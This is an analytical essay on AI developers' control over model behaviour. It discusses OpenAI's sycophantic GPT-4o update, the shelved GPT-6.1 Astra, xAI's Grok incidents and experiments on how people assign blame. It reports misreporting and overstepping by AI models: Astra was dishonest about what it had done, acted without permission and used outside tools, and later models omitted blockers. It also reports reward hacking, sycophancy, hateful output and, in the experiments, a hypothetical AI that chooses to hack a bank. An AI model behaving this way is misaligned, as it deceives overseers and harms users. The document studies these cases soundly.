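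### When a developer should have known

Whether a developer should have foreseen emergent misalignment therefore depends heavily on the date. It would be unreasonable to blame a developer for not predicting in 2024 that training on insecure code could make a chatbot recommend an overdose. From February 2025, developers who followed the research had reason to test a fine-tuned model with questions on unrelated subjects, which takes a few dozen answers and very little money. By late 2026, they could also screen the data beforehand and test the model at several points during training. Skipping these checks becomes harder to excuse as they become better known and cheaper, although the forecasts are unreliable, which limits how much anyone can demand of developers.

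Developers who know about emergent misalignment can still miss new instances of it. Evans told Qureshi that Anthropic's researchers had reproduced it in conditions close to the company's normal training, using a Claude model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Anthropic also trains "helpful-only" models, which answer even dangerous requests, to measure what a model could do without safeguards. In 2026, some of these models were found to have malicious tendencies of their own. Evans said that Anthropic had not intended this and that the people using the models to develop new ones had not realised it.

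A small business that fine-tunes a licensed model has a stronger excuse for missing emergent misalignment than Anthropic, which is better placed than almost any other company to anticipate it. The excuse is weaker if the business knew its training data contained harmful advice and tested the model only on its intended task. In either case, judging the company fairly requires knowing what methods were available when it trained the model. People will find this harder to remember as emergent misalignment comes to seem obvious.

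## What OpenAI said when it withdrew a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them so readily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had discussed this kind of failure beforehand, unlike emergent misalignment.

OpenAI explained the withdrawal twice in one week. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it apologised for answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous" and gave the cause in general terms. A few days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it described the training, the tests and the decision to release the update, including a warning from its own testers that the first post had left out. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, had called the first post "relatively thin". He compared the second to a good outage postmortem, the report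 engineers write after a service fails, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug".

### How small changes added up

For each GPT-4o update, OpenAI tested many small adjustments separately, combined them in one model and then evaluated that model. The April version combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

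The reward in reinforcement learning combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In simplified form:

total reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is the score from one signal and each w is its weight. OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers can illustrate how two changes that are harmless on their own might do harm together. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 points less than a frank one. If one change to the training adds 0.2 points to the flattering answer, the frank answer still scores 0.1 higher. If a second change adds another 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

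OpenAI gave a similar explanation, which it called an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs-up data probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user also added to the flattery, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company did not report checking its explanation directly by retraining the model without each change in turn.

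### Why the update passed its tests

The updated model generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to questions on subjects such as suicide and health, but none of its release tests specifically tracked sycophancy.

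The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up clicks. A model that has learned to please people will do well on such a test, so the result was weak evidence that the answers were good for them. OpenAI conceded that the A/B tests lacked the right signals. Flattery that is pleasant at first may also harm someone who uses the chatbot for weeks, and OpenAI admitted in its first post that it had focused on short-term feedback without fully considering how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

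OpenAI's staff also talk to each new model before release, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some expert testers said that this one "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these subjective impressions justified holding back an update whose test results looked good. It released the update, and later called that "the wrong call".

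Someone who read only the first of the two posts would probably have seen the failure as an unintended side effect of training. The second post also describes a decision people made after hearing a warning, which makes the failure look much more preventable.

### How OpenAI withdrew it

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours, so some users had the faulty model for up to five days. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

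| Action | Kind of control | What it could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the system prompt | Steering | Reduce much of the harm quickly, without changing the weights |
| Restoring the earlier version | Stopping | Remove the faulty model, but not every tendency to flatter |
| Revising the training and the use of feedback | Steering | Make sycophancy rarer in later models |
| Letting behaviour faults block a release | Stopping | Keep a model from users if someone detects the fault in time |

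None of these actions guarantees that ChatGPT will never flatter anyone, and OpenAI did not claim otherwise. The rollback worked much as it does for ordinary software. OpenAI had kept the earlier weights, so it could restore them without finding out exactly what had gone wrong. People who assumed that the company could quickly undo the change were right. Building a new version with the intended improvements but without the flattery was harder, because that depended on steering.

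### What OpenAI could have foreseen

OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the release. Its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not yet made that work part of the release process. It also knew it had just started rewarding the model for pleasing users. These facts would have been reason enough to measure sycophancy before the release even if every tester had been happy with the model.

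Other things became clear only afterwards, including how the separate changes would combine, how far the model would go beyond flattery, and what the testers' unease meant. OpenAI wrote that, looking back, the testers' assessments "were hinting at something important". Hindsight is most likely to mislead here because, as Fischhoff's experiments would suggest, a vague complaint about tone seems more important once everyone knows that the tone was a problem.

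How strong the warning was on 24 April depends on how often testers complain about updates that turn out well, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Suppose that one update in ten is bad, and that testers sense something wrong with every bad update but also with half of the good ones. After a complaint, the probability that the update is bad is

(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18

On these invented figures, a complaint raises the probability of a bad update only from 10 to 18 per cent, but an 18 per cent chance may still justify a delay. OpenAI presented the choice as launching the update or withholding it, though it could also have waited a few days while someone investigated what the testers disliked. Waiting would probably have done little harm, since the company expected the changes to be fairly subtle and had not planned to announce them.

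This argument that OpenAI could have prevented the release relies only on what the company knew at the time. Within a week of the rollback, OpenAI was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, which suggests that such tests were feasible. It had also already identified this risk, although the right test is easier to pick after a failure.

The severity of the harm was harder to foresee. OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. This only partly excuses the company, because it was already testing how its models answered questions about suicide and health.

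### Guardrails, safeguards and specifications

AI companies take several of their words for control from engineering, where the words describe firmer things. A guardrail on a road, for example, is a physical barrier. In its first post on sycophancy, OpenAI promised "more guardrails to increase honesty and transparency". But honesty depends on meaning, which no filter can check perfectly, so these guardrails can only steer the model's behaviour.

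"Safeguard" is also less definite than it sounds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, the company does not release highly capable models until their risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal group recommends which safeguards are needed, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee. About a week before the GPT-4o update, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of another provision, which says OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so the promise depends partly on what other companies do.

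The Model Spec is closer to a statement of aims than to a specification that a manufactured part must meet. OpenAI said it shows "what we're aiming for" and added that stating goals is not enough without strong tests. The GPT-4o update showed this when it passed the company's review despite behaving in a way that the Model Spec discouraged.

OpenAI also uses comparisons, as in September 2026, when it described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" than an earlier model to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Tests can support such a claim, and OpenAI cited its own. But readers can't tell from the comparison how often jailbreaks still succeed.

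OpenAI is often frank about its limits. After the sycophancy episode, it wrote, "We can't predict every issue". In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted the company's statement that it "cannot rule out" that the forthcoming model had critical hacking abilities. That statement concerned what the model could do rather than what it would choose to do, so it reflects a limit on OpenAI's knowledge more than on its control.

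In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks, and other safety-critical industries already use them. OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

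Reassurances and admissions often appear in the same document, so OpenAI is not simply telling the public one thing and specialists another. "Control" can also mean different things in different statements. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company wrote that AI should "ensure that people remain in control of the future". This statement describes a goal for humanity's relationship with superintelligence, and they proposed limiting how capable such systems become relative to people. A reader could easily mistake the statement for a claim about how firmly OpenAI controls its current products.

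### From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra

After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised that faults such as deception could block a release. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quoted OpenAI's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

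OpenAI appears to have kept its promise in this case, though the decision was easier than the one in 2025. The GPT-4o update had passed its tests, and only the testers' impressions counted against it, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on the alignment tests. The episode therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would now hold back a model because of testers' impressions alone, which it also promised to do. It does show that a developer can stop a release without being able to steer the model's behaviour. OpenAI could keep Astra from the public entirely, but its training had produced a model that was less honest than the one before.

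In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with some known faults. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI had used the same kind of remedy against GPT-4o's flattery and GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins.

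If OpenAI discloses a fault before release and one of these omissions later causes damage, the company can hardly say that it could not have foreseen it. Any dispute about blame would be about whether the release was reasonable and whether users had enough warning.

OpenAI can be much more precise about how it stops work on a model. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a mechanism that halts a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Earlier in the year, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer.

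A fast off switch helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and an agent can do a lot of damage in 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's approach as "defense in depth", which combines training, isolated environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

### Whether presentation changes beliefs about control

If company language affects how controllable people think models are, changing how a model is described should change those beliefs. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they recruited US adults without specialised knowledge of AI or computer science and randomly assigned each person to watch one of three videos or none. They analysed data from 470 people, roughly 117 in each group.

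Each video lasted less than five minutes and included the same introduction, conclusion and short account of how language models learn from data. The rest of each video presented language models in one of three ways: as machines, with an explanation of how they generate text; as tools, with a description of the tasks they suit; or as companions with agency and intentions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. They also answered five separate questions, including how confident they were that they could get a language model to do what they wanted.

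| Group | Confidence in getting models to do what one wants (1 to 7) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 4.70 | 4.50 to 4.91 |
| Machine video | 5.15 | 4.94 to 5.35 |
| Tool video | 5.39 | 5.19 to 5.60 |

Explaining the mechanism raised people's confidence by 0.45 points, and presenting models as tools raised it by 0.69. The confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the effects were roughly 0.4 and 0.6 standard deviations, which is quite large for a video of a few minutes. The companion video mainly affected beliefs about minds. People who watched it gave an average rating of 2.76 across the 40 capacities, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They also trusted models' answers less than people who watched the tool video did (4.31 compared with 4.77).

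Learning how a model generates text made people more confident of directing it, though specialists cite the same mechanism as a reason for caution. Both reactions can be reasonable, because participants were asked about their own ability to use a model, not whether a developer could prevent a false or harmful answer. People who understand how a model works may well write better prompts. Someone could therefore become more confident of getting a useful summary from a chatbot but less confident that its maker can rule out mistakes. The videos also did not affect people's confidence that they could write code to modify a model, even with training.

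In a second experiment, with 604 people in August 2025, participants answered factual questions with the help of prepared answers from a fictitious language model, some of which contradicted themselves. Those who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on the self-contradictory answers. An accurate explanation can apparently make people both more confident users and more careful readers.

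Chen and colleagues also review earlier experiments in which conveying uncertainty made people rely less on a language model's answers. This suggests that candid wording can affect how people behave, though uncertainty about one chatbot answer is different from a company's doubt about its whole product. Neither kind of study tested words such as "guardrails", and the videos were much more detailed than most company announcements. These experiments therefore don't establish that company language makes the public overestimate developers' control, though the claim is plausible.

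### Two criticisms of company messaging

One objection to this language is that companies promise too much control. Words like "guardrails" and "specification" suggest limits that a model cannot cross, and people who take them literally will reasonably see a later failure as a broken promise. On this view, companies helped create the expectations that specialists now call naive. The objection has some merit for OpenAI's first post on sycophancy, in which the company promised guardrails after its steering had failed, but less for the second, in which it warned that its tests would not catch everything.

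The opposite objection is that claims of unpredictability can serve as an excuse. A company that releases a model knowing it may misbehave has made a choice, and saying "nobody can predict these systems" makes the result sound beyond the company's control. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI could not predict every issue, but it had discussed this one and had chosen not to wait. To its credit, the company did not rely on that excuse, and wrote that it was "ultimately our responsibility" to interpret users' feedback correctly.

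Warning that a forthcoming model may have critical hacking abilities also tells customers and investors that the model is very capable. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock market listings. OpenAI's actions are better evidence of its concern than its words. Pausing training and shelving a nearly finished model are expensive, so the concern was probably not just for show, although outsiders cannot see all of the company's reasons. In the same month, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Two leading companies with similar technology gave the public very different messages, so neither message is a reliable guide to how controllable the technology is.

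OpenAI replied to Axios that it had "always said we would take action" if a model's capabilities called for it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations that study AI systems, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They can publish their findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

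## How xAI explained Grok's offensive posts

OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's flattery on the combined effect of several training changes. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave a simpler explanation when its chatbot Grok misbehaved in May and July 2025, saying that Grok's instructions had changed. Grok replies publicly to posts on X, the social network Musk also owns, so anyone could see both failures as they happened.

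### The "white genocide" replies

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok began mentioning claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that the replies went on for a few hours, and that one was to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. xAI said the next day that an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, made at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time, had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI did not quote the instruction or say who had written it. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* noted that many people guessed from the hour that Musk was responsible.

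xAI reversed the change. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that the change had bypassed the company's review process, and its promise of extra checks on employees. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reported.

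The company had given a similar explanation three months earlier. In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin of xAI told critics that a new employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had added the instruction. He said the company had removed it as soon as people pointed it out.

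By May, xAI knew that one person could change what Grok told the public. A review step that nobody can skip is an ordinary software control, and it works even if a language model's response to a new instruction is unpredictable. So people who thought xAI could have prevented the May replies were probably right.

### Sixteen hours in July

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". That weekend, xAI added a line to the published system prompt telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to Maginative, xAI also updated code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the text reaches the model. Grok then praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler".

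The update was active for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July by xAI's own times. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported that Grok's X account was frozen that evening, though people could still talk to the chatbot privately. xAI also deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt.

xAI published its full explanation on 12 July. Willison (2025) reproduces the part describing its "ablations", tests that remove one piece of a system at a time to see whether the fault disappears. These tests pointed to three instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its answer. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. xAI concluded that these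 instructions had led Grok to set aside its core values to give an engaging answer, and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. The company removed the old code and said it had rebuilt the system that had contained it.

But Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the first of those lines does not appear in the prompt history xAI had published since May. Outsiders who looked for the cause in the published prompts found the "politically incorrect" line, and many blamed it. Despite its promise of openness, xAI had not published the text it said caused the offensive posts.

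### What a single altered line explains

This kind of explanation fits the view that a language model is a machine that follows typed instructions. xAI identified a few words and when they took effect, and it can delete them. Some journalists applied the same view to language models in general. 404 Media wrote that they are "reflections of the people who program them", and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* concluded that, whatever values their training data contain, "ultimately they express what their creators tell them to". There appears to be no poll on what the public made of either incident, so this section has to use these articles and the suspicions of users on X as a proxy for the lay view.

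That view is close to the truth for the May replies, because someone did tell Grok what to say about a political subject. It is still not known whether that person also told Grok to raise the subject with people asking about baseball, or whether the model applied the instruction more widely than the person intended.

It fits the July posts less well. None of the three lines xAI blamed mentions Jews, Hitler or Nazism. How likely Grok was to give a particular answer can be written as

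P(answer | instructions, thread; weights)

The update changed Grok's instructions, and users supplied the thread it replied to. Grok's weights, set in training months before, determined what replying "just like a human" would look like in an argument on X. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who formerly worked at Twitter, told Engadget that a model pretrained on hateful material can imitate the worst people on the internet. A model trained without any such material would probably not produce it, whatever tone it was instructed to use.

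xAI's ablations therefore establish less than they seem to. If the posts stop when engineers remove a line, the line was necessary for the posts in that model. To find out how much the model contributed, they would have to give the same lines and threads to other models and compare the answers, and xAI reported no such test. Its statement that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), is fair if it means that nobody had changed the weights. It is wrong if it means that the weights had nothing to do with the result.

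Musk at first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July, the day xAI gave its explanation, he wrote that hours of work on the system prompt had failed to fix Grok because "too much garbage" was coming from the underlying model, as Maginative reported. He had made a similar complaint in June, when Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) reported a plan to have Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and to train a new model on the result. Musk owned the company and had ordered its staff to change Grok's politics, but he was finding that changing the prompt was not enough.

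### Behaviour that nobody typed

Two more faults appeared within days in the newly released Grok 4, and neither required an offensive instruction. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison, Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, found jokes about the previous week's events and answered "MechaHitler". xAI also said that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it reasoned that an AI has none and looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI responded with new instructions telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and to distrust web content about itself. It treated these instructions as a stopgap for a fault in the model itself, including a note in the prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" (The Decoder, 2025).

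The New York Times tested how far instructions could shift Grok's answers by asking different versions the same questions. According to The Decoder's summary, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, mainly those about government and the economy. On abortion and discrimination, Grok still leaned left. Most of xAI's changes were short instructions like "be politically incorrect". They worked quickly and with little effort, but their effect varied by subject, which suggests that Grok does not simply follow instructions.

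### How specialists read the July posts

Specialists disagreed about the cause. Snoswell, who studies AI accountability at Queensland University of Technology, wrote in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* that the published instructions were "likely key factors" and that Grok's behaviour came at least partly from its design. Snoswell also described other ways xAI had shaped Grok's behaviour, including guidance telling the people who rate its answers to look out for "woke ideology". Messing thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt, but stressed that nobody outside xAI had enough information to be sure.

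Messing was speaking before xAI published its findings. If those findings are accurate, Messing's guess about the trigger was wrong, but the advice on prevention holds up better. Messing said that developers who want to keep a chatbot from posting racist material should use fine-tuning, or at least run a program to detect hate speech, because relying on a prompt would be like attaching a plane's wings "with duct tape". xAI announced a check for hate speech before Grok posts on X, but only after the offensive posts had appeared.

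Patrick Hall, who teaches machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR that models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Goedecke, a software engineer, argues more specifically that a prompt pushes a model towards one of the personalities it learned from its training text, and that models easily fall into the familiar ones. When asked in another incident whether Musk had visited Jeffrey Epstein's island, Grok answered in the first person, as though it were Musk. Goedecke was willing to bet that a prompt had told it to respond as Musk would, which is plausible but only a guess.

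The American Prospect (2025) compared the July posts to emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code made a model malicious in general. The magazine wrote that the finding had surprised researchers but that "on reflection it makes perfect sense", though findings often seem obvious in hindsight. The comparison is also loose, because those researchers changed a model's weights, whereas xAI reported changing only the text given to Grok. In both cases, however, a narrow change brought out a much wider pattern the model had already learned.

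*xAI and Grok say sorry for ‘shocking behavior’* (2025) quotes the historian Angus Johnston, who made the most direct challenge to xAI's account. He pointed out that Grok had started one antisemitic exchange itself, with nothing hateful earlier in the thread, and kept going when several users objected. This counts heavily against Musk's suggestion that users had manipulated Grok. It counts less against xAI's fuller account, because the company also said that the instructions could lead Grok to give controversial opinions simply to engage the user.

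The timing of the July update and the wording of the three lines are known only from xAI. It is safe to infer from how language models work that training played some role, but which training mattered is much less certain. Grok had learned partly from posts on X, and Musk had asked users there to send in "politically incorrect" facts, but Snoswell notes that nobody outside xAI knows whether it used their submissions. Outsiders also could not check whether deleting the instructions was enough to stop the posts, because Grok's account was frozen the same day.

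This uncertainty does not excuse the release. xAI could not have predicted the word "MechaHitler", but it had told a chatbot to copy the tone of threads on X, some of which are hateful, and to publish the results without a person reading them first. Testing the new instructions on a few dozen hateful threads would have taken little effort. Once it had a reason to investigate, the company isolated the three lines within four days.

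### The images of January 2026

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users posted photographs of real women and children and had Grok undress the people in them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that researchers had found Grok making thousands of sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent.

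In this case, xAI could restrict the photo-editing feature without retraining the model or knowing why it produced those images. On 9 January it limited image generation to paying subscribers. On 14 January X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis", including for paying users. According to DW, a further measure stopped users from generating such images where they are illegal.

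These steps differed in strength. Charging for the tool made its users easier to identify, but subscribers could still make the images. The block on revealing clothing targeted the harm directly, but it could miss some requests because it depended on detecting both a real person and a type of clothing in each one. X did not announce a complete ban on editing photographs of people, which would have left much less to detect but would also have removed harmless uses.

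The results were patchy. A day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the block was not yet working. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still available on Grok, though xAI could have blocked new images without removing old ones. More seriously, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated that finding in October but did not say when the tests were run.

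"They could have stopped it" is true of these images, though not of every offensive sentence Grok might write. xAI controlled the feature that did the harm, the harm was plain to see on its own platform, and it restricted the feature within days once the pressure was strong enough. The later leaks show how hard it is to filter a tool that remains switched on, but they don't excuse leaving it open to everyone. The D.C. Attorney General went further in the letter *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images*, alleging that xAI had "purposely designed" Grok to be able to make explicit material.

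### What regulators did

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later Ofcom (2026) called the new restrictions "a welcome development" but kept the case open. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. On 26 January the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

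The British case has moved slowly. In February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), so the investigation covered only X, the platform where people shared the images. Ofcom then announced an audit in which its researchers would use Grok on X from test accounts. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), but it had still not decided whether X broke the law. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

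The Commission's case was also unresolved in early December 2026, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Hindsight is less likely to distort the case's central question than most arguments about blame, because the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess their risks in advance. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation covers, among other things, whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment of Grok's functions before deploying them. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them mentioned Grok. One considered the spread of child sexual abuse material on X and rated it a "low risk item".

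## Whom people blame when an AI system does harm

When Grok praised Hitler, people could blame xAI, Musk, the users who had argued with the chatbot, or the chatbot itself. It is hard to study how people divide blame in real cases like this, because the facts are in dispute and many observers already have opinions about the company. Psychologists therefore use invented incidents, which they can change one detail at a time. These experiments are relevant to judgments of control because people tend to blame whoever they think could have prevented the harm. People may also overestimate how much control someone had if they already blame that person.

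### A request for money

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, reports five online experiments with adults in Britain and the United States. Each participant read a short story in which a widely used AI system, or in one experiment a person, hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank and caused millions of dollars in losses. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and foreseeability. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without that party's contribution.

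In Study 1, 50 participants judged a case in which a user called Henry Brown asked an AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decided by itself to hack a bank. Participants rated the AI higher than Henry as a cause (80.4 against 42.2), gave it more blame (78.4 against 45) and rated the outcome as more foreseeable to it (67.9 against 38.1). Of their written explanations, 26 per cent referred to intent or foresight and 20 per cent to autonomy.

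Study 2 changed who had chosen the crime, with between 50 and 60 people reading each version.

| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to hack the bank | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chose both to seek money and to hack | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants put more of the blame on Henry when he specified the hacking than when he only asked for money. In a third version, the AI also chose the goal. Henry told it only about his political ambitions and his wish to fund a campaign, and it inferred that money would increase its own influence. Participants blamed him as much in this version as when he had asked for money. The average was near 50, but the standard deviation was about 35 points, so participants disagreed widely about his share of the blame.

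In Study 3, participants gave Henry a blame rating of 87.1 when he hacked the bank on an AI's orders and 93.9 when he chose the crime himself. In Study 2, they gave an AI in the same two positions 47.5 and 73.8. Following orders reduced blame by 26 points for the AI but only 7 for the person. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to depart from its instructions. That would fit the common picture of a chatbot as a programmed machine, although the researchers did not measure how much control participants thought anyone had.

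### Adding the developer

None of these stories mentioned the AI's developer. Study 4, with 159 participants, added the developer, again in two versions. In one, Henry ordered the hack. The developer's tests before release had shown that the AI could identify banking infrastructure and suggest ways to attack it, but the developer released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the other, Henry asked only for money and the AI chose to hack. The developer had not done enough security testing, and Henry had left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping.

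| | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User ordered the hack, developer ignored a test result** | | | |
| Cause | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| Blame | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| Foreseeability | 71.3 | 53.5 | 80.8 |
| **AI chose to hack, developer skipped adequate testing** | | | |
| Cause | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| Blame | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| Foreseeability | 25.1 | 60.5 | 61.7 |

Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions. They blamed it about as much for skipping the tests as for ignoring a result. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 points less blame for skipping the tests to 13 points more. Yet they rated the outcome as much less foreseeable for the developer that had not tested properly. On this evidence, a company would gain little in public opinion by choosing not to find out what its model can do. However, the versions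 also differed in that Henry was a criminal in one and only careless in the other, which may have affected how participants judged the developer in comparison with him.

The developer's presence also lowered Henry's blame when the AI had chosen the crime, from 49.7 in Study 2 to 36.4. His ratings for cause and foreseeability fell by similar amounts, even though the new story gave people another reason to blame him, his failure to supervise the AI. The AI's blame fell from 73.8 to 68.5, a change small enough to be due to chance. When Henry had ordered the hack, the developer's presence made almost no difference to his blame.

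Carro and Lagnado's data do not establish their conclusion that adding a human actor affects only how people judge the other humans. Henry's ratings for cause, blame and foreseeability fell more than the AI's, but the difference was not significant. Study 5 also provides evidence against the conclusion. It left out the developer and described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the steps and a tool that carried them out. When the AI had chosen the crime, Henry's blame rating fell to 28.2, lower than in Study 4, although the story contained no new human. Perhaps people blame a user less whenever they have more parties to consider, whether or not those parties are human.

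A further limitation, more important for the dispute between lay people and specialists, is that both stories present the developer as at fault, because it either had a warning or skipped its checks. In the second, experts also say that proper testing could have anticipated the failure. Participants therefore did not have to decide whether the developer could have prevented the hack, and the study does not measure how they would judge a developer that tested carefully and still missed the problem.

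### Foreseeability after the fact

Every story opened with investigators confirming the hack, so all participants knew about the harm before they rated anything. Hindsight bias may therefore have raised the foreseeability ratings by an unknown amount. Without that knowledge, the developer's rating of 61.7 might have been 20 or 60. The 19-point gap between the two versions is more informative, because both groups knew the outcome. To measure hindsight bias, researchers would need a group that did not know about the hack, like the foresight group in the Duluth flood experiment.

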